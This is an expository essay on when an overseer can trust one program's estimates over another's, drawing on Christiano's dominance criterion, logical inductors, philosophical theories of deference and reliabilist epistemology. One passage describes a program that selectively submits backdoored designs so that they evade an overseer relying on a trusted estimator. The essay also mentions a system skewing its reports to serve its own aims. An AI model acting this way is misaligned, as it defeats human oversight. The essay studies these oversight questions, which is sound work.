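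𝔼[X · *w*(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] · *w*(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every continuous weight *w* between 0 and 1. If *w* were allowed to be 1 when F holds and 0 when it does not, dividing both sides by the probability of F would give back the original formula.

Suppose the evaluator thinks A's estimate of X is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501. X is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the evaluator learns that A's estimate is below 1/2, its own estimate of X becomes 1, while A's is 0.499. Suppose instead that the evaluator weights each case by a number that rises from 0 when A's estimate is 0.45 to 1 when it is 0.55. The weights are then 0.49 for the first case and 0.51 for the second, so the evaluator's weighted estimate of X is 0.49, and the weighted average of A's estimates is about 0.50.

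The remaining gap of 0.01 shrinks as A's possible estimates move closer to 1/2, but it does not disappear. For quantities like this one, dominance can hold only approximately. Christiano was not sure his condition was exactly right, and he found it trickiest for these quantities.

The remedy resembles earlier work by Christiano and others on mathematical languages that describe themselves. A sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that means "this sentence is false". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports that such a language can still contain its own "subjective probability" function.

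In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Christiano's co-authors on that result, illustrates it with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". A reasoner can consistently assign it a probability of almost exactly 30%, while thinking there is about a 30% chance that its own probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. The reasoner can be certain that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but can't tell whether it is above or below 0.3.

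Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can learn to behave in this way. Their *logical inductors* are programs that give credences to mathematical statements and revise them with more time to think. The credences act as prices for bets, and no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount. For a series of statements of the form "my credence in this statement today is below *p*", a logical inductor's credences converge on *p*. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), when *p* is 80%, the credences come so close to 80% that bettors using efficient strategies cannot tell whether they are slightly above or below it.

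All of this holds only if the evaluator cannot predict A's answer exactly. An evaluator who could tell in advance that A would report 0.499 would also know that X is 1, and would disagree with A without learning anything else about either program.

### Two programs with the same output

The evaluator's ignorance of what a program will output also matters for ordinary questions. Let X be 1 if 113,327 is prime and 0 otherwise, and suppose the evaluator has not checked. About one in five numbers of this size ending in 7 is prime, so the evaluator's credence that X is 1 is about 0.2.

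One program divides 113,327 by every whole number from 2 to 336, and outputs 0 if any division is exact and 1 otherwise. This settles whether 113,327 is prime, because any composite number smaller than 337 × 337 = 113,569 has a divisor in that range. Another program's only instruction is to output 1. Since 113,327 is prime, both programs output 1, and the truth test would rate them equally.

The evaluator does not trust the programs equally. It has read the dividing program's text but has not run it, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the program will output 1. The program's expected output is therefore 0.2, the same as the evaluator's own credence. If the evaluator then learns that the output is 1, its credence rises to 1. The dividing program meets the trust condition on this question.

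The evaluator can easily see that the program with the answer written in will output 1, so the program's expected output is 1. But the evaluator's credence that the number is prime is still 0.2. The condition already fails, and learning that the program did output 1 doesn't change either value.

Christiano says that dominance is a property of the descriptions of 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂. Two programs may compute the same expectations, yet the evaluator may trust one that did a lot of work to reach a result and not one that has the result hard-coded. So even a complete list of A's and C's answers isn't enough to decide whether A dominates C.

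### Uncertainty about what a program will output

The evaluator in this example already has all the facts needed to answer the question, since the text of the dividing program determines its output. But the evaluator lacks the result of the calculation. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called *logical uncertainty*.

Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about mathematical truths. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as certain of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. Yet it would be more sensible for someone who has not calculated the digit to give the claim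 a credence of about 10%.

An evaluator who obeyed these laws perfectly would know that 113,327 is prime, assign that claim a credence of 1, and expect both programs to output 1. Both programs would then meet the condition, so it would not distinguish the one that did the work from the one with the answer written in.

This would also undermine the whole comparison between A and C. If an evaluator knew the text and inputs of both programs and could see everything that followed from them, the evaluator could never learn anything new from F. The dominance condition would reduce to 𝔼[X] = 𝔼₁[X] for every X, which does not involve C, so A could dominate C only by having exactly the evaluator's beliefs. This did not matter in the hidden die example, because the programs had seen something the evaluator had not. But Christiano wants to compare programs that draw different conclusions from the same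 data, so he needs an evaluator who has not already drawn all of those conclusions.

Logical inductors are one model of such an evaluator. They can assign an expectation to a program's output, much as probability theory does to the roll of a die. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors trust their own future credences. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a credence above *p*, with the threshold blurred as before, its present credence in that statement becomes at least *p*.

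This result falls short of what Christiano needs because it concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later self and does not show when the reasoner should trust A over C. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and the known construction uses computing resources inefficiently. Christiano wrote in 2019 that he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that really applied to his setting.

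Researchers have since formulated related conditions for *heuristic estimators*, procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from a given set of arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives an example in which one argument alone leads to an estimate of 90.5. Given only that argument, the estimator should also give 90.5 as its estimate of the answer it will reach after considering a second argument. This corresponds to 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X]], with the estimate based on both arguments replacing A's.

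The paper also proposes a stronger condition called error orthogonality. It is modelled on a law of probability by which the error in a well-founded estimate is uncorrelated with the information behind it. The weighted form of dominance has the same structure, because it can be rearranged as

𝔼[(X − 𝔼₁[X]) · *w*(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 0.

The evaluator expects A to make errors, but does not expect anything in A's or C's beliefs to show which way they will go.

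### Where justification comes in

The two primality programs differ in roughly the way a justified belief differs from one that is merely true. The evaluator trusts the dividing program because it checks for divisors and would have output 0 if it had found one. The other program is also right, but the evaluator has no reason to expect it to be. Its answer is like a person's correct guess that it is raining when the curtains are closed.

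Christiano gets this result without stating what makes a basis for belief good. The evaluator's expectations determine which descriptions the evaluator trusts, and the formula then checks whether A's estimates deserve that trust given those expectations. An evaluator with different expectations would judge the same programs differently. For example, an evaluator who was superstitiously certain that all numbers ending in 327 are prime would accept the written-in answer as readily as the calculated one, and the formula would not rule this out.

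## How much deference does trusting a program require?

For A to dominate C, the evaluator must adopt A's estimates exactly and learn nothing more from C. Philosophers have proposed several principles for deferring to an expert, which may be a person, a program or anything else whose credences seem worth following. Some of these principles require much less deference than dominance does, which raises the question of how much an overseer needs.

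### Copying the expert

The best-known principle, *Reflection*, tells anyone who learns an expert's credences to adopt them exactly. Let P be the expert's credences, whatever they are, and let ρ be one particular set of credences that the expert might have. An evaluator with credences π satisfies Reflection if

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q*)

for every statement *q* and every possible ρ. A similar principle applies when the evaluator learns only the expert's credence in *q* itself. The two are not equivalent, and Gallow (2023), in *Local and global deference*, works out exactly when they come apart. Dominance is close to Reflection applied to A, with the information about A blurred to avoid paradoxes, and with the further demand that C's beliefs change nothing.

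Reflection fails when experts doubt their own expertise. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that either you or Imani is the expert on some matter. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. You then learn that the expert, whoever that is, has a credence of 1/2 that Imani is the expert. Imani has no such doubts, so the expert must be you, and your credence that Imani is the expert should fall to 0, whereas Reflection would keep it at 1/2.

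Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its own credences are the expert's. They explain why an evaluator who thinks the expert might be modest cannot satisfy Reflection. If a modest expert's credences are ρ, the expert gives the statement "P = ρ" a credence below 1. An evaluator who learns that P = ρ gives that statement a credence of 1, and so has not copied the expert.

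Programs can also be modest in this sense, because some, such as logical inductors, may be unable to work out their own credences exactly.

### Anti-experts

*New Reflection* tells the evaluator to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning the same fact about itself:

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q* | P = ρ).

This solves the problem with Imani. If you are the expert and learn that the expert's credence was 1/2, you too will conclude that Imani is not the expert.

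However, New Reflection permits deference to an expert that is always misleading. Suppose a coin has landed and the evaluator has a credence of 1/2 in heads. The expert gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever side is up, so its credence in heads is 0.2 if the coin landed heads and 0.8 if it landed tails. The evaluator knows this, so on learning that the expert's credence in heads is 0.2, it concludes that the coin landed heads. The expert would draw the same conclusion if it could see its own credence, so New Reflection holds.

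Yet an expert that has to bet without seeing its own credence will bet on the wrong side every time. The evaluator, with a credence of 1/2 in the truth, is always closer to the truth than the expert is. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert an anti-expert. New Reflection allows deference to it because the principle concerns only what the expert would think after learning its own credences, and puts almost no limits on its current credences.

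### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring that the expert take any decision on your behalf, using its beliefs and your aims. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*. If 𝔼 is the evaluator's expectation and 𝔼₁ the expert's, Total Trust requires that

𝔼[X | 𝔼₁[X] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity X and every threshold *t*. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, the evaluator's own estimate becomes at least *t*. Applying the formula to −X gives the corresponding rule for estimates of at most *t*.

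The anti-expert fails this test. An evaluator who learns that the anti-expert's credence in heads is at least 0.8 gives heads a credence of 0.

A better expert has credence 0.9 in heads if the coin landed heads and 0.2 if it landed tails. An evaluator who learns that this credence is at least 0.9 becomes certain of heads, which is more than Total Trust requires. The expert satisfies Total Trust although it is modest and Reflection rules it out.

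Dominance rules this expert out as well. An evaluator who has heard nothing from the expert has a credence of 0.5 in heads but expects the expert's credence to be (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and Dominance requires the two to be equal. Dominance can therefore rule out a program that the evaluator would let make every decision. The gap matters little if A knows its own credences almost exactly, as a logical inductor eventually does.

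If we ignore the blurring of thresholds, dominance implies Total Trust. If the evaluator learns that A's estimate is at least *t* and then expects what A expects, its own estimate must also be at least *t*.

Total Trust allows an expert only limited self-doubt. In each of the expert's possible states, its credences must be a weighted average of what it would believe if it knew its own credences and the other credences it thinks it might have. The better expert's 0.9 meets this condition because it equals 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2. The anti-expert's 0.2 can't be an average of 1 and 0.8 because it is lower than both. The evaluator's own credences must also be an average of the ones the expert might have.

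The principle has to cover quantities as well as statements. Dorst and colleagues describe an evaluator who gives three possible outcomes credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. This evaluator trusts an expert's credence in every statement, even conditional on other statements. But whatever the outcome, the expert considers a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 on the three outcomes favourable. An evaluator who let the expert decide would therefore always take this bet, on which it expects to lose 0.26.

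### Why trust and delegation go together

The connection with decisions is easiest to see in a choice between a gamble that pays X and a fixed sum. Suppose Total Trust fails because an evaluator who learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least *t* would still estimate X at less than *t*. If the fixed sum is just below *t*, the expert will take the gamble exactly when its estimate is at least *t*, which is when the evaluator expects the gamble to pay less than the fixed sum. The evaluator would therefore rather take the money than let the expert choose.

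Suppose Total Trust holds and there are two options. The expert chooses the first when it expects the first option's payoff minus the second's to be at least 0. An evaluator who learns this also expects the difference to be at least 0, so it has no reason to regret letting the expert choose.

Modesty makes the proof harder when there are more options. An expert that is unsure of its own credences is also unsure what it will choose, so it may expect its favourite option to do better than the delegated choice. If the evaluator preferred some option to delegating, one of the expert's possible states would have the largest such margin, *t*, with O as the favourite option. If the evaluator then learned that the expert expects O to beat the delegated choice by at least *t*, it could infer that O is the expert's favourite and therefore is the delegated choice. The difference between them would then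 be 0, but Total Trust requires the evaluator to expect a difference of at least *t*.

### Trust as expected truth

Dorst and colleagues also prove that an evaluator totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if it expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own under every proper scoring rule for estimates.

An evaluator that trusts an expert would leave decisions to it. Reporting an estimate is such a decision if the payoff depends on accuracy, and under a proper scoring rule, the expert expects to do best by reporting what it believes. The evaluator must therefore expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own. Conversely, if trust fails at some threshold, one can design a proper scoring rule that gives most of its weight to estimates near that threshold, and under that rule the evaluator expects its own estimate to be more accurate.

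Molinari proves a version for all quantities at once by treating a set of beliefs as a willingness to accept some gambles and refuse others. Beliefs are inaccurate to the extent that they involve accepting losing gambles and refusing winning ones, with each mistake weighted by the amount at stake. Gambles that the evaluator and the expert would treat alike cancel out of the comparison. Given Total Trust, the evaluator expects the expert to do at least as well on the remaining gambles.

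The theorem has to cover every proper rule, because expecting the expert to have a better Brier score is not enough for Total Trust. Suppose an evaluator gives three outcomes credences of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expert has the same credences if the third outcome occurs, and credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The evaluator expects the expert's Brier score to be at least as good as its own on every statement about the outcome, and better on some. But on learning that the expert's credence in the first outcome is at least 0.9, the evaluator raises its own only to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so Total Trust fails. If the evaluator lets the expert decide whether to pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on the first outcome, the expert will buy it in the first two cases, and the evaluator's expected loss is 2.5 cents.

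These results show that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting a program to be closer to the truth. An evaluator can expect this even though no program could be closer on every question. The theorem calculates the expectation from the evaluator's own credences, so a superstitious evaluator can still trust a program whose answer was written into it.

The proofs assume a finite number of possibilities, but Christiano's tables of beliefs are infinite. The proofs also compare an expert with the evaluator, and do not yet cover how A compares with C.

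### Trusting an expert about one subject

Total Trust covers every quantity, but most experts know about only a few subjects. An evaluator may trust a weather forecaster about rain but ignore the forecaster's views on share prices. One can therefore restrict Total Trust to quantities that depend on a particular question.

Suppose the evaluator expects a forecaster's next hundred forecasts to turn out as follows:

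| Forecast of rain | Number of days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 |
| 25% | 52 | 13 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

The evaluator's credence in rain on any one day is 40%. Learning that the forecast is at least 75% raises this credence to 27/36 = 75%. The evaluator's credence also meets the other thresholds when it learns that the forecast does, so the evaluator trusts the forecaster about rain. But learning that the forecast is exactly 75% raises the evaluator's credence only to 21/30 = 70%, which violates Reflection.

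Suppose that each day someone offers a ticket that costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. An evaluator without a forecast would never buy it. The forecaster would buy it on 36 days and make $1.08 in total, because its profit on the six days when rain is certain exceeds its loss on the 75% days. An evaluator who heard each forecast before deciding would buy only on those six days and make $1.68. Whatever the price, the evaluator can expect to do at least as well by letting the forecaster decide as by deciding without a forecast. At some prices, it can expect to do better still by hearing the forecast and then using its own judgement.

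This difference between trust and Reflection can arise even when the forecaster is immodest, meaning that it knows its own credences perfectly. Dorst and colleagues note that for an expert that is certain to be immodest, Total Trust and Reflection are equivalent when the evaluator defers on every question, but not when it defers on only one. The theorem about accuracy still holds for a single quantity. For decisions restricted to one subject, they prove that preferring to delegate implies trust and conjecture that trust implies preferring to delegate.

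### The better program may still miss something

An evaluator may think A is better than C for every decision and still want C's report. Suppose the evaluator's credence that a design contains a backdoor is 1/2. A's test is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a backdoor, and C's independent test is right 60% of the time. A therefore reports a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, and C reports 0.6 or 0.4.

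The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one source is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who uses probability correctly can expect to do at least as well with it. This is equivalent to being able to imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first. Reversing A's answer at random three times in eight makes it right 0.9 × 5/8 + 0.1 × 3/8 = 60% of the time, the same as C's. So nobody who can consult only one of the two programs should choose C.

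But C's real test adds information because its errors are independent of A's, unlike those of a noisy copy. If A's test indicates a backdoor, the odds of one are 9 to 1. They rise to 13.5 to 1, a credence of 0.93, if C's test agrees, and fall to 6 to 1, a credence of 0.86, if it disagrees. A therefore does not screen off C, and so doesn't dominate it, even though A is the better program for every decision.

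The relation an overseer needs depends on what C can do with its extra information. If C is only an alternative source of advice and the overseer can consult just one program, it is enough that A is the better one. This is not enough if C chooses which designs to submit. Suppose half of all designs have backdoors and C, to get one through, submits only designs that its own test marks as having one. Then 60% of the submitted designs have backdoors. When A finds nothing wrong with a design, it still reports a credence of 0.1 in a backdoor, but the correct figure is now 1/7, or about 0.14. Anyone with C's information could predict this error. An engineer who relies on A's reports and rejects designs with more than a 12% chance of a backdoor would approve designs that he ought to reject.

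A's average accuracy over all designs would not reveal this problem, because C does not submit designs at random. Screening off would prevent this kind of selection, because C's finding would have no bearing on the question once A had reported.

Even screening off may not be enough if the overseer has other information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the question is whether they match. A has a test that answers this correctly 90% of the time, and C knows only how the second coin landed. On its own, C's knowledge is no evidence about whether the coins match, so A's answer screens it off. But an overseer who has seen the first coin could work out the answer with certainty from what C knows, while A's test alone would be only 90% reliable.

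*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) identifies the condition that guards against this. One source is more valuable than another for every decision, whatever other sources are available, exactly when each of the first source's possible reports either settles the question or contains everything in the second source's report. Dominance comes close to this condition because it applies to every quantity, including how the second coin landed, and A can match C on that question only if A knows what C knows.

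Knowing how reliable two sources are doesn't tell us whether one contains all the other's information. A test with 60% accuracy could be a noisy copy of one with 90% accuracy, or independent of it. If Blackwell's criterion ranks two sources, they could have arisen in a way that gives the better-informed program everything the other knows. But Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica show in *Information Hierarchies* that for some larger collections of sources, the better-informed programs cannot all know everything that the less informed ones know.

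### Deferring to two experts

Suppose an evaluator thinks that A and C might give different answers. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that the evaluator cannot consistently plan to adopt either program's answer when only that answer is available and to average the two answers when they disagree.

For an equal split, the proof is short. Let *a* and *c* be the two programs' credences. If the evaluator adopts *a* on hearing only from A, but would adopt (*a* + *c*)/2 on hearing from both, then its estimate of *c* after hearing *a* must be *a*. Otherwise, its credence on hearing only from A would not be the average of the credences it might have after also hearing from C. By the same reasoning, its estimate of *a* after hearing *c* must be *c*. It follows that 𝔼[*ac*] = 𝔼[*a*²] = 𝔼[*c*²], and so

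𝔼[(*a* − *c*)²] = 𝔼[*a*²] − 2𝔼[*ac*] + 𝔼[*c*²] = 0.

The evaluator must therefore be certain that the two programs will give the same answer.

With the two backdoor tests, an evaluator who sees only one program's credence should adopt it. But if A reports 0.9 and C reports 0.6, the evaluator should move to 0.93, higher than either, because the two reports are based on independent evidence for the same conclusion.

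Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility to a larger class of methods for combining opinions. They consider several ways to avoid it, including trusting the experts less than perfectly. They also find it odd that, under Gallow's conditions, whether one can trust one expert depends on the features of the other. This seems less odd when comparing two programs, since what C knows determines whether A's report is enough.

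### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers of authority disagree about a similar question. Linda Zagzebski argues that when people recognise someone as an authority on a question, that person's belief should replace their own reasons. Jennifer Lackey argues that even expert testimony should be weighed alongside other evidence. Dominance corresponds to replacement, since the evaluator sets aside both its own estimate and C's. Total Trust is compatible with weighing, because an evaluator can trust the forecaster in this sense and still answer 70% when it reports 75%.

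The main argument for replacement is based on track records. If an expert is right more often than you are, overruling the expert whenever you disagree will make you wrong more often than deferring would. Suppose the evaluator runs C's 60% test itself. It would be right 60% of the time if it always followed that test, and 90% of the time if it followed A.

But this argument only counts against weighing the tests badly. An evaluator who gives each test its proper weight never overrules A on whether a backdoor is more likely than not, because when A reports one, the credence is at least 0.86 even if the other test disagrees. The second test matters only for decisions that depend on whether the credence is above, say, 0.9. For those decisions, weighing is better than replacement because replacement discards the second test's result.

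Replacement also gives strange results when an expert makes an obvious mistake. If a program with an excellent record reports that 113,326 is prime, the evaluator can see that the number is even and should not ignore that. Weighing therefore has higher expected accuracy unless the expert's report already covers everything relevant that the evaluator knows. The practical case for replacement is stronger when people can't tell how much weight their own reasons deserve. Someone who cannot follow an engineering design may do better to accept A's answer than to adjust it by instinct.

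### Programs with different aims

So far the expert has used its own beliefs to serve the evaluator's aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system whose aims may differ from their own. It assumes that the person and the system each choose whatever they expect to best serve their own aims.

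The main theorem concerns a person who would let the system decide in every possible situation. It assumes a sufficiently rich set of possible actions and a system that is certain of its own beliefs and aims. Under these assumptions, letting the system decide everything makes sense only if the two agree almost perfectly. After learning what the system believes and wants, the person must never prefer one action to another unless the system does too.

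A single disagreement is enough to rule out complete delegation. Suppose the person would prefer action *a* to action *b* if they learned that the system had a particular set of beliefs and aims, but a system with those beliefs and aims prefers *b*. Then consider a choice between *a* and *b* that makes a difference only if the system has those beliefs and aims. If it does, it will choose *b*, and the person would have done better to choose *a*.

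Delegating a limited range of decisions is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, a person has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and the system shares the person's aims but is badly underconfident. Its credence in rain is 0.6 whenever it will rain and 0.4 whenever it will not. The person should let the system decide on any simple bet about rain, whatever the odds, even though they may disagree about particular bets. For example, if a bet wins 10 cents when it rains and loses 90 cents when it does not, the system will refuse it even at a credence of 0.6. A person who knew this credence would be certain of rain and accept the bet.

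The system's aims can also differ from the person's if its information is valuable enough. In another example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it closed. Bob learns one amount that the box does not contain before he decides. He values each gain at the square root of its size and each loss at minus the square root of its size, so the possible loss of $400 deters him less than it deters Alice. If he decides for her, Alice gains about $23 on average. In the paper, Alice also pays Bob a $50 fee. The paper's scoring method still favours delegation, but with that fee she would lose money on average.

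Alice can also do worse by deferring to a better-informed Bob if his aims differ from hers. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so Alice expects to gain 2 by always opening it. Bob again learns one of the amounts that the box does not contain. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her average gain to 2.33. But if half the time he values every payoff at 4 more than she does, and the rest of the time at 3 less, letting him decide lowers her average gain to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

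Finally, Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable system may face different decisions. If Alice can choose from three boxes and Bob can choose from the same three and two better ones, she may gain by delegating to him even if he knows no more than she does. If Bob's worst option were better for her than her own best option, she might gain even if he wanted to harm her. But delegating to a more capable system can also be more dangerous, because it may have much worse options too.

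These cases concern a system that acts, whereas an overseer asks A only for answers. A's aims still matter if they affect what it reports, even though dominance doesn't test them directly. An evaluator who suspects that A skews its estimates to serve those aims will not adopt the estimates unchanged, so A will fail the dominance test however much it knows.

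## What separates an earned answer from a lucky one in a program?

Under dominance, the evaluator must recognise which reports have a good basis. Philosophers who study knowledge have tried to describe a good basis directly, and a small example shows how well their theories work.

Three programs report that 113,327 is prime, which is true. The *constant program* answers "prime" to every number. The *stored-answer program* has a single entry, listing 113,327 as prime, and gives no answer for any other number. The *dividing program* is a quicker version of the one described earlier. It divides a number by every prime up to its square root and answers "prime" if each division leaves a remainder. For 113,327 this takes 67 divisions, by the primes from 2 to 331.

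The dividing program seems to have earned its answer, while the constant program was lucky. The stored answer is harder to classify because it could have come from a calculation or a guess.

### Having reasons

On a traditional view, a belief is justified if the believer has good reasons or evidence for it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, cites two versions from the 1950s. Roderick Chisholm held that knowledge requires adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer held that it requires the right to be sure.

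The dividing program does best on this view. Its remainders, such as 4 after dividing by 7 and 5 after dividing by 11, are evidence that the number is prime. The other two programs have no evidence, unless the stored entry comes with a note of its source.

But the dividing program may erase each remainder before starting the next division. By the end it would hold only the answer, just like the stored-answer program. People also forget their evidence, and *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) argues that a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten why they formed it, because memory preserves the justification. If only present reasons counted, the dividing program's answer would lose its justification once the program erased the remainders.

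The remainders also prove nothing without the theorem that every composite number has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, and the theorem need not appear in the program. The programmer may be the only one who knew it. Adding the theorem to the program's data would not help much, because the program would still need a step that applies the theorem to the remainders, and one could then ask what reason it has for taking that step. Human reasoning has the same problem. Dogramaci (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, points out that most people never think about whether their inferences are valid, and doubts that recognising validity could explain why the most basic inferences are rational.

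The best-known argument for requiring reasons is Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant. Norman's power is reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it. If he suddenly becomes convinced that the President is in New York, he will probably be right, yet many people would call his belief irrational. Others hesitate, and Dogramaci notes that responses to such cases vary with cultural background.

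In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis objects that arguments like BonJour's assume we can easily separate a believer's perspective from the processes that produce the belief. The separation is even less clear for a program. The dividing program's remainders are both its evidence and part of the process that produces its answer.

### Reliable methods

Goldman proposes that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. This theory, called *reliabilism*, does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable or to be able to defend the belief, so Norman's belief counts as justified.

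One of Goldman's examples shows why the cause of a belief matters. Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth through confused reasoning. He could not have been wrong, since a mathematical truth holds whatever anyone believes, but his belief is clearly unjustified. The constant program is in a similar position.

Reasoning needs a slightly different standard, because even good reasoning gives false conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. A belief is then justified if every step in its history was reliable or conditionally reliable.

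It makes sense to judge the stored answer by how it was produced. If the programmer divided 113,327 by all 67 primes and copied the result correctly, the answer is justified. If the programmer guessed, it is not, even though the program's text would be the same. In his reply about lookup tables, Christiano likewise traces an answer to its source, saying that the computation to worry about is the one that produced the table.

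A process can be unreliable even when each of its steps is reliable. If each of the 67 divisions has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 51%. Goldman concedes that his principles would still count the conclusion of such a chain as justified, but says he is describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem. For someone relying on a program that takes thousands of steps, the reliability of the whole chain matters more.

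Goldman also considers Jones, a man whose parents tell him that his memories of being seven are false. His memories are accurate and his parents are lying, but he has strong reason to trust them. If he ignores them and keeps believing his memories, his beliefs come from a reliable process but still seem unjustified. Goldman therefore also requires that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give up the belief. By this standard, a division program that ignored a credible but mistaken warning about its processor would not be justified in its answer.

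The *deceived believer* raises the opposite problem. Stewart Cohen imagined someone who reasons carefully from experiences produced by an evil demon. Almost all of his beliefs about his surroundings are false, so his way of forming them is unreliable. Yet most people would call him rational, because he does everything a careful person would do. A tampered processor that never returns a remainder of 0 could put a program that tests for primes by division in a similar position. The program would call every number prime, although its code hadn't changed.

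Reliabilism has just as much trouble with a benevolent demon. If the demon made wishes come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but it would still seem a bad way to form beliefs. Goldman considers several replies, including judging processes only by how they perform in our own world. He finally suggests that we call beliefs justified when we *believe* the processes behind them are reliable, even if we are mistaken. This explains people's verdicts by the beliefs of the person judging, much as Christiano relies on an evaluator.

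### Which process has to be reliable?

A belief comes from a particular sequence of events, which happens only once. Reliability is a property of types of process, which can happen repeatedly, and every sequence belongs to many types. The *generality problem* is the problem of saying which type counts. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilism has no definite consequences until someone does so.

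In the main example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief belongs to several types: seeing, identifying a tree by its leaves, and, because the window is solid, identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. These types differ greatly in how often they lead to true beliefs.

The constant program makes the differences easy to calculate. One can describe what it did when it answered "prime" for 113,327 in several ways:

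| Type of process | How often the answer is true |
|---|---|
| Saying "prime" to a number near 113,000 | about 9% |
| Saying "prime" to a number near 113,000 that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | about 32% |
| Saying "prime" to a number near 113,000 with no divisor from 2 to 100 | about 70% |
| Saying "prime" to 113,327 | 100% |

All four descriptions are accurate, but the program is very unreliable under the first and infallible under the last. We can't choose the first because we already think the program was lucky, since the theory was meant to explain that judgement. Conee and Feldman therefore demand a general rule for choosing the type.

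Goldman saw this difficulty and suggested that a relevant process must accept inputs with any content. This requirement would exclude the last row of the table, but it would not settle whether the constant program is right 9% or 32% of the time.

Choosing the most specific type gives a definite but bad answer. If a type includes only processes with exactly the same causes, they will normally all lead to the same belief. When that belief is a mathematical truth, the type is automatically 100% reliable. Ordinary beliefs face a similar problem. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who decides that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with that number of notches, the most specific version of his method never fails, so his superstition counts as a way of gaining justified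 beliefs.

According to PhilArchive's guide to the topic, it is unsettled whether any proposed solution to the generality problem works. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification faces the problem, while Conee (2013) argues in *The specificity of the generality problem* that only reliabilism and a few similar theories do.

Christiano's criterion avoids the choice of type by using everything the evaluator knows. An evaluator who knows only the approximate size of the number has a credence of about 9% that it is prime, and one who has also ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors has a credence of about 32%. The constant program's output of "prime" changes neither figure, because it gives that output for every number. The percentages in the table are then the credences of evaluators with different amounts of information, so nobody has to decide which is the program's true reliability.

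### Does readable source code settle it?

Programs may seem to escape the generality problem, because anyone who can read a program's source code can see exactly what it does. William Alston made a similar proposal about people. He thought each belief comes from one psychologically real function, a rule that turns certain features of experience into certain beliefs, and that this function determines the relevant type of process.

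Conee and Feldman reply that several such functions operate at once. A pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling at some pressure, and of a liquid boiling. Nothing in physics makes any one of these the real process.

The same thing happens with fully readable code. Suppose a program answers "not prime" if a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and "prime" otherwise. Near 113,000, the whole program is right about 82% of the time, but when it answers "prime", it is right only about 32% of the time. The final instruction, which answers "prime", would be right about 9% of the time if it ran on every number. All three figures are correct for the instruction that produced the answer for 113,327, and nothing in the code shows which one to use.

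The code also does not show which numbers people will enter. Cryptographers often use products of two large primes. If a program received only such numbers, the answer "prime" would be wrong every time.

The dividing program, however, has a perfect record on any selection of numbers, because one can prove from its source code that it gives the right answer for every whole number above 1, provided that the hardware works. Source code settles the question when it allows such a proof, but programs complicated enough to need an overseer rarely come with a proof. Source code also can't settle whether the stored answer was earned, because it doesn't record where the answer came from.

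### Ruling out luck

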